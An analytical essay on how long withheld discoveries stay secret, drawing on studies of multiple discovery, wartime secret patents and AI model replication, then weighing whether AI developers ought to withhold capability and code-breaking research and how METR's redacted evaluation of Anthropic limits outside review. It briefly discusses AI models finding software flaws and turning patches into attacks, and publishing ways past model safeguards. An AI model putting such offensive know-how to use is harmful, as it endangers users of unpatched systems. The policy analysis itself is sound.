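The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent rediscovery is the norm in science. He called a discovery that several people make separately a multiple, and one that a single person makes a singleton. His thesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so singletons need a special explanation. One of his examples was the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without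 knowing of his work.

Merton's dataset had 264 multiple discoveries made between 1600 and 1950. Evidence about such cases is often in diaries, letters and notebooks as well as published papers, as Merton (1963) notes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. A notebook can reveal a discovery that its owner never announced. But this evidence still favors famous scientists, because people are more likely to preserve and study their papers.

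A list of multiples also cannot show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody has counted the ideas that only one person had. Similarly, Merton admitted that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed.

It is also hard to establish that a rediscovery was independent. According to *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), half-formed ideas can spread as gossip until they reach somebody prepared to act on them. That person may not remember a casual remark or recognise it as a hint, so some of the rediscoveries in the table could be reconstructions from hints.

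Merton's simple model of multiples has not held up as well as his general claim. The model assumes that the number of people who make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if finders turned up at random at a steady average rate, so very few discoveries should have many finders. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found a long tail instead, with some discoveries having far more finders than the model predicts. The tail appeared in Merton's cases, in a later collection of 1,434, and in 12,564 influential papers that they grouped by the older work each had displaced. The last test is the weakest, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. But if the long tail is real, a single rate of rediscovery can't describe both obscure results and widely sought ones.

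Finding a rate requires a record of nearly everything people in a field have worked on. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found one in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The bank hides it from competitors until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later.

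Hill and Stein looked for molecules that at least two teams had uploaded before any of them could see the others' work. They found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 (5 per cent) of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. A team that had submitted its paper had about a 3 per cent chance of losing a race before publication. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed estimated that chance at 27 per cent on average.

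This evidence isn't limited to famous discoveries, because the data bank includes dull proteins as well as celebrated ones. The bank also records when each team uploaded its work, so the discoveries can be dated. It still misses teams that gave up before uploading anything. The scientists' large overestimate is a reason to be careful when an author says that somebody else is bound to find a result soon.

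The 5 per cent figure is consistent with the many reconstructions in the table. The teams Hill and Stein studied did not know they were racing, whereas most of the people who reconstructed a withheld detail had read an announcement. The figure therefore comes closer to measuring independent rediscovery alone, and it covers only a few months.

Extending Hill and Stein's 3 per cent to longer periods is risky because it covers only the wait for publication. Clancy assumes that another team has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing a given idea each year, and calculates a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. But if the wait in Hill and Stein's figure averages four months and the risk never changes, that chance falls to 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent.

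The chance that someone else finds an idea depends as much on its importance as on how much time passes. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins in one of Hill and Stein's datasets received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He suggests that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, in which case the chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Dangerous or valuable methods are probably closer to that yearly rate, provided that other people can see in advance that they would be important.

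### Secrets that the government opened all at once

The best check on survivorship bias is a large set of secrets that were later released whether or not they had leaked. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

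Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the secret applications from agency records. To see whether their contents had spread during the war, he took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He then tracked how often the words appeared each year in the full text of other patents and in Google's scanned books.

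Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more or less common than the other new words, after allowing for their usual differences. In 1945 their use jumped in both collections and stayed higher. The use of words from patents that officials had considered restricting but left open did not jump in the books. Gross concluded that the orders had been fairly effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

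That is evidence that the information mostly stayed secret for years, and the table contains almost no evidence of this kind. It is limited, though, because a rival who reinvented a device might have given it another name, and a spy would not have described it in a book. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the patent orders may not fully explain the secrecy. Gross left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the mass release. The authors and companies in the table mostly relied on their own restraint, and many had announced what they were hiding.

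Two of the wartime applications, both for cryptographic inventions, stayed secret for more than half a century, until 2000. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for less than a third of that time.

Successful secrecy also held back later invention. Among companies and inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret for longer. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on work. Other inventors did build on the ideas, but they started late.

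The Cold War, which partly separated Soviet and American mathematicians, is a looser comparison. Clancy writes that Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Even when nobody has ordered secrecy, an idea can stay on one side of a border for decades if few people on the other side are looking for it.

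### Four explanations for how long secrets last

A detail should stay secret for less time when a larger number of capable groups are looking for it. Stein (2021) found that protein structures with more scientific potential drew more competition and that teams finished them faster. React2Shell drew exceptional attention, and its secret lasted 30 hours, while GCHQ's first secret lasted more than six years at a time when few outsiders studied cryptography. GPT-2 does not fit this pattern, because the first groups to copy it chose not to publish, and the public waited 189 days for a copy.

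The cost of repeating the work explains some of the longer waits in machine learning. GPT-3 took millions of dollars of computing and stayed out of reach for 23 months, whereas the DNS flaw, which Flake guessed with little work, stayed secret for 13 days. But cost doesn't explain why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years, since its rediscoverers could test it on a personal computer.

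Published material can also reveal most of a secret. Google's team had published its key technique four months before it announced the hidden circuits, and the AlphaFold 3 paper outlined the program's steps. Both secrets lasted about four months or less. GPT-3 is the exception, because OpenAI published its design and training settings and outsiders still took almost two years to share a model that matched it.

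The table seems to support the idea that secrets last less time when their existence is announced. In the 18 timed cases that outsiders knew about, the secret lasted a median of about four months. In the five that nobody announced, the median was three years and four months. Much of this gap may have other causes, since four of the five are cryptographic discoveries from the 1970s. The times are also measured from different points, the announcement in the first group and the discovery in the second. Meltdown and Spectre do not fit the pattern, because several teams found them within months without any announcement.

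The explanations overlap too much to separate with only twenty-three intervals. For example, few people were looking for what GCHQ discovered, and GCHQ hadn't announced it. GPT-3 was expensive, and few groups could have built it at the time. Cost seems to matter most when outsiders need a finished product, such as a trained model, and matter less than whether anyone is looking in the right place when they need only an idea.

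### Knowledge and objects

All seven rediscovery labels in the table are on rows about knowledge, such as a method of attack or a training technique, which can occur to anyone with the right background. The table also has 11 rows about objects, such as weights, datasets and bacterial samples, which have to be copied or rebuilt, if code, a gene sequence and the evidence shown to METR count as objects too.

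| Withheld thing | Cases | Rediscovery | Reconstruction | Leak | Published by owners | Obsolescence | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 19 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Objects | 11 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked within two weeks. The other timed objects took four to 23 months because somebody had to rebuild them. The high cost of rebuilding an object can protect it for years, but anyone who holds a copy can end that protection in an afternoon by leaking it.

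Withheld knowledge often gets out more gradually, as announcements, old papers and former employees each reveal part of it. Such hints help much less when someone needs an object, such as a trained model. Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved only about 8 per cent of the computing.

Ideas and objects also differ in how they can be protected. Better security can reduce the risk that someone steals a model, but it cannot stop another team from having the same idea. Even a well-secured object can still become less protected as rebuilding it gets cheaper. By 2024, training a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model cost only around $20. A newly found bacterium, by contrast, cannot be rebuilt from a general description, and the CDC had to wait at least two years for a sample of the botulinum strain.

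Studies of knowledge by Merton, Hill and Stein, and Gross give some idea of how often people reach the same result or keep one secret, but none of them measured how often the holders of a valuable file lose control of it.

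## Whether AI developers should withhold capability and attack research

Both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI described staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from security research. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy the model, objected that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that neither side should take the comparison for granted, because many harms from AI can't be fixed quickly the way a software flaw can be patched.

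### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Publication does little harm if attackers would soon have found the method themselves, or if they lack the skills and equipment to apply it. Defenders gain little if they already knew about the danger. The benefit also depends on how many people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

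Publishing a software flaw usually does more good than harm, at least once the maker has had time to write a patch. The case for withholding is much stronger in nuclear engineering, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbours defend against one.

They placed AI closer than software to the nuclear end because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, a useful habit that no update can change. Software that detects fakes helps only partly. Grover's makers found that the articles left after they removed those their detector caught were harder to detect. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor ordinary calls.

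Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". They considered only security, so publishing in those cases might still be worthwhile for the benefits to science or the economy.

The warning against copying the habits of computer security still holds, though partly for a different reason. It was based on the expectation that AI would do most of its damage in social life. By 2026, the abilities that developers most conspicuously withheld were for attacking software and cryptography. Software can be patched, but patches protect people less than they did in 2020, because Claude Mythos Preview could turn a patch into a working attack in under a day. AI and computer security have become more alike, mainly because software has become harder to defend.

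Shevlane and Dafoe recommended that researchers make the decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the common argument that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise every group can justify publishing by saying that the others will, even if all of them would prefer restraint. This approach worked for about six months with GPT-2, when several groups copied the model and kept their copies private. It has become harder to follow, since it works badly if a capable rival has already decided to publish, as DeepSeek did with R1.

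### Withholding, publishing and structured access

The best argument for withholding a method is that a laboratory can still publish it later, whereas publication cannot be undone.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness mostly beneficial in the short term but made a longer-term argument for secrecy. If laboratories share their science and source code, there may be little gap between them when very advanced AI arrives. If a laboratory then adopted a safety measure that slowed its work or reduced its AI's performance, a less careful rival would overtake it. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety measures and about a laboratory's goals, so his argument for secrecy covers methods that make AI more capable. It works only if the leading laboratory uses its lead to be careful.

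*Why a research ban?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, goes further and opposes all research into more efficient algorithms. The reason given is that if someone found a way to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need much more intrusive measures to prevent it, and those measures would fail sooner. Opposing the research is more consistent than relying on secrecy, because a laboratory that withholds such a method cannot stop others from finding it.

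People who favour publication worry instead that secrecy mainly handicaps defenders. Gidney came to this view after an outsider matched Google's hidden circuits, and Vanya Cohen had argued similarly that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on detecting its text. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) applies the argument to cryptography. Castro, who writes for a Washington technology think tank, recalls that in 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, who later published the weakness in master-key systems, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

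This is a good example of outsiders finding a mistake the designers had missed. It is weaker evidence about when to publish, because hardly anyone depended on the Clipper Chip yet, so Blaze's paper put few people at risk. Castro's position allows for some delay, since he supports "responsible disclosure" as well as open research.

Toby Shevlane proposes structured access as an alternative to publication and complete secrecy. Scientists can study a model and companies can build products on it, while the developer can still withdraw an ability that people misuse. The approach has spread so widely since GPT-3 because neither of the other options offers this combination.

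But structured access works much better for a model than for an idea, because nobody can use a training method without learning it. A service can sometimes apply a secret attack on people's behalf, for example by checking whether their keys are weak, but Bernstein and Lange used ROCA's checking tool as the starting point for reconstructing the attack. Even for a model, structured access does not prevent distillation.

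### Letting the state review findings first

The fourth position is that a government agency should see dangerous findings before anyone else and decide who learns of them. The NSA's proposed "first look" at code-breaking discoveries would do this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in the December podcast but did not endorse each proposed rule. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it.

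VandeHei supports the same view on practical grounds, arguing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". A laboratory also cannot know which military or diplomatic systems depend on an algorithm it has weakened, but the NSA can find out and warn their owners privately.

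Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's limits would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the story's unnamed sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories worked on code-breaking throughout, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of a 90-day lead.

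Soghoian's argument is strongest against stopping the research. If a laboratory finds a weakness and withholds it, it can at least tell defenders to hurry, whereas if it stops looking, a foreign laboratory may find the weakness first and warn nobody. The argument is weaker against a first look, which would not give the United States a monopoly but could still delay publication by a few useful months.

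A better reason to distrust a first look by the NSA is that the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays unrepaired. Castro points to documents that Edward Snowden made public in 2013, which exposed the agency's secret influence over a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. Soghoian also asks who first found the new weaknesses, since the companies say these "have always existed". Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about them.

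Review could also drive away the people who would repair the cryptography. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own research. The speaker in a keynote posted online by Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, argues that earlier government control "starved" academic research on cryptography. A secret reviewer is also hard to hold to account. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and it is not clear why it keeps this quiet.

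### Fix time against rediscovery time

Withholding a detail helps if defenders can finish their work before someone else finds it, and if they can do that work without knowing it. The four positions differ mainly on whether these two conditions hold. People who want to withhold details expect rediscovery to be slow or the fix to be quick. Those who want to publish expect rediscovery to be quick or the fix to be slow, or think defenders need the detail. Structured access and state review give the detail to some defenders without making it public.

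Commey's model quantifies the first condition. If the owners never publish, the chance that a user finishes the fix before other people find the secret is r/(r + f), where f is the average time the user needs for the fix and r is the average time the others need to find the secret.

| Withheld detail | Average time to fix | Average time until others find it | Chance the user finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
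| Software flaw, few people searching | 30 days | 6.9 years | 99% |
| Software flaw, many AI searchers | 30 days | 7 days | 19% |
| Encryption weakness, a fast-moving company | 6 months | 1 year | 67% |
| Encryption weakness, a slower organisation | 3 years | 1 year | 25% |

RAND measured the 6.9 years in its study of one group's flaws. The other figures are assumptions, though six months is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for moving their own systems. Three years would take an organisation to the end of 2029.

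The maker of a piece of software needs every detail of an unpatched flaw, but ordinary users need only the patch. Coordinated disclosure suits this case because it gives the details to the few people who can use them for defence. The second row of the table is a reason to shorten embargoes rather than abandon them. If others are likely to find the flaw within a week, a maker that takes a month to patch it leaves its users exposed, and they may need a warning or a temporary defence before the patch is ready.

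A weakness in widely used encryption is a harder case. Users can replace an algorithm without knowing what is wrong with it, and Anthropic and OpenAI say that everyone can respond by following the NSA's steps. So the second condition mostly holds, which favours withholding the method. But the first may fail for everyone who moves slowly. They also need to know which algorithms are affected, since few organisations can replace everything at once. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, but in the final year or two of the transition it would probably help the owners of old equipment more than attackers, because most systems would be safe by then and the owners would need to decide which of the rest to replace first.

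The test is least useful for a training method that makes models more capable, because there is no patch to finish. The nearest equivalent is work on safety, law and security that has to be ready before many groups have such models. Most of that work can be done without the training method, so the second condition is often met. But nobody knows how long the work will take, and competitors may need only months to catch up, as DeepSeek did when it matched o1 after 130 days.

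Withholding a training method also does not protect people from the laboratory that keeps it. If that laboratory spends its four months making a more capable model, the delay has protected its sales without making anybody safer. Bostrom's case for secrecy would be much stronger if the laboratory had committed in advance to how it would use the time.

Publishing a way to get past a model's safeguards is like publishing a software flaw when the developer can repair the model on its own servers. There may be no comparable fix for copies that people have downloaded.

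### What outside reviewers lose

In November 2026 METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but without most of its best evidence. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

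Anthropic had explained its general policy a few weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, including details of computing and training. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access, and they publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. A team from METR has access much like an employee's. This kind of structured access to evidence let METR see far more than any outsider could have learned from a published paper.

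The arrangement also limited how Anthropic could use its power to redact. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say which findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the missing evidence would help other companies automate their research, publishing it could speed up the race that METR was trying to assess. Readers who worry about that race have a reason to accept the redactions, even if Anthropic also benefits from them.

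The case for publishing the evidence comes from Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote it in September and was not responding to these redactions. She gives three reasons:

- Companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.
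- Scientists outside the companies can contribute to safety standards only if they know what is happening, and they have less to gain from moving fast.
- Readers can judge whether an evaluator is competent, or too friendly to the company, only if they can see what its conclusions rest on.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. But her third reason applies strongly to the November report, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its interpretation of that evidence.

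In an earlier example, Anthropic's public risk report in August left out important details about the speed-up from AI, which it described as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was or how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

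The case for redaction is strongest for details of how Anthropic gets the speed-up and weakest for measurements of its size. A competitor could learn very little about how to automate research from a figure such as 1.97, but the public would have learned a good deal from it. Some evidence will fall into both categories, and outsiders cannot tell how much of each Anthropic removed.

The published conclusion may also have helped competitors. Cottier thought that publicity about GPT-3 did more than its technical details to speed up the development of similar models, and a report that AI has roughly doubled a leading company's pace obviously encourages others to invest in the same thing. If the conclusion did help competitors, the redactions protected less than Anthropic hoped. That would be a poor reason to hide the conclusion, since governments and the public need it most.

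Reviewers with deeper access seem to face more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The November team saw much more and could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Two reviews don't establish a pattern, but a company with a legal right to redact has more reason to use it when evaluators know its secrets.

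Setting a release date for the withheld evidence would meet part of Cotra's objection, with only a modest downside. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, and methods change quickly, so most evidence about October 2026 should be much less useful to a competitor a year later. Scientists could still use it to check METR's reasoning.

### Whether AI makes secrets shorter-lived

AI could shorten how long a secret lasts just by adding searchers. Suppose one run of a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for a thousand runs and more than 99.9 per cent for ten thousand. Anthropic used about a thousand runs in the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw. But runs of the same model are not fully independent, and if the model consistently misses that kind of flaw,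 more runs may not help.

The evidence so far is suggestive. Linux developers receive several AI-assisted reports of the same flaw on the same day, and two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other. But people are searching much harder than before, often with the same tools. Neither case provides a rate that can be compared with earlier rates.

To settle more of the question, researchers could repeat the 2017 study of bug reports and separately count matches made with the same AI tool. Laboratories could also publish a dated fingerprint of a file describing each important discovery, then release the file once it was safe. This would show how much time separated the finders.

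The third is an experiment that a software maker could run on a recently reported flaw that is still private. It would ask AI models to find the flaw many times, giving half the runs no hint and the other half only the planned announcement. The difference in how often the two groups succeed would measure how much the announcement helps in finding the flaw, which none of the historical cases can isolate. The maker could do this before finalizing the wording, and could report the result without publishing the flaw.

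AI may also make defenders faster. In the formula r/(r + f), dividing both times by ten leaves the chance unchanged, so secrets that last a shorter time do not necessarily protect less. AI can already help find flaws and may help programmers write patches quickly. It is less likely to speed up replacing car-key chips or equipment whose built-in cryptography cannot be updated. Secrecy will probably lose most of its value for systems like these, where AI speeds up the search much more than the repair.
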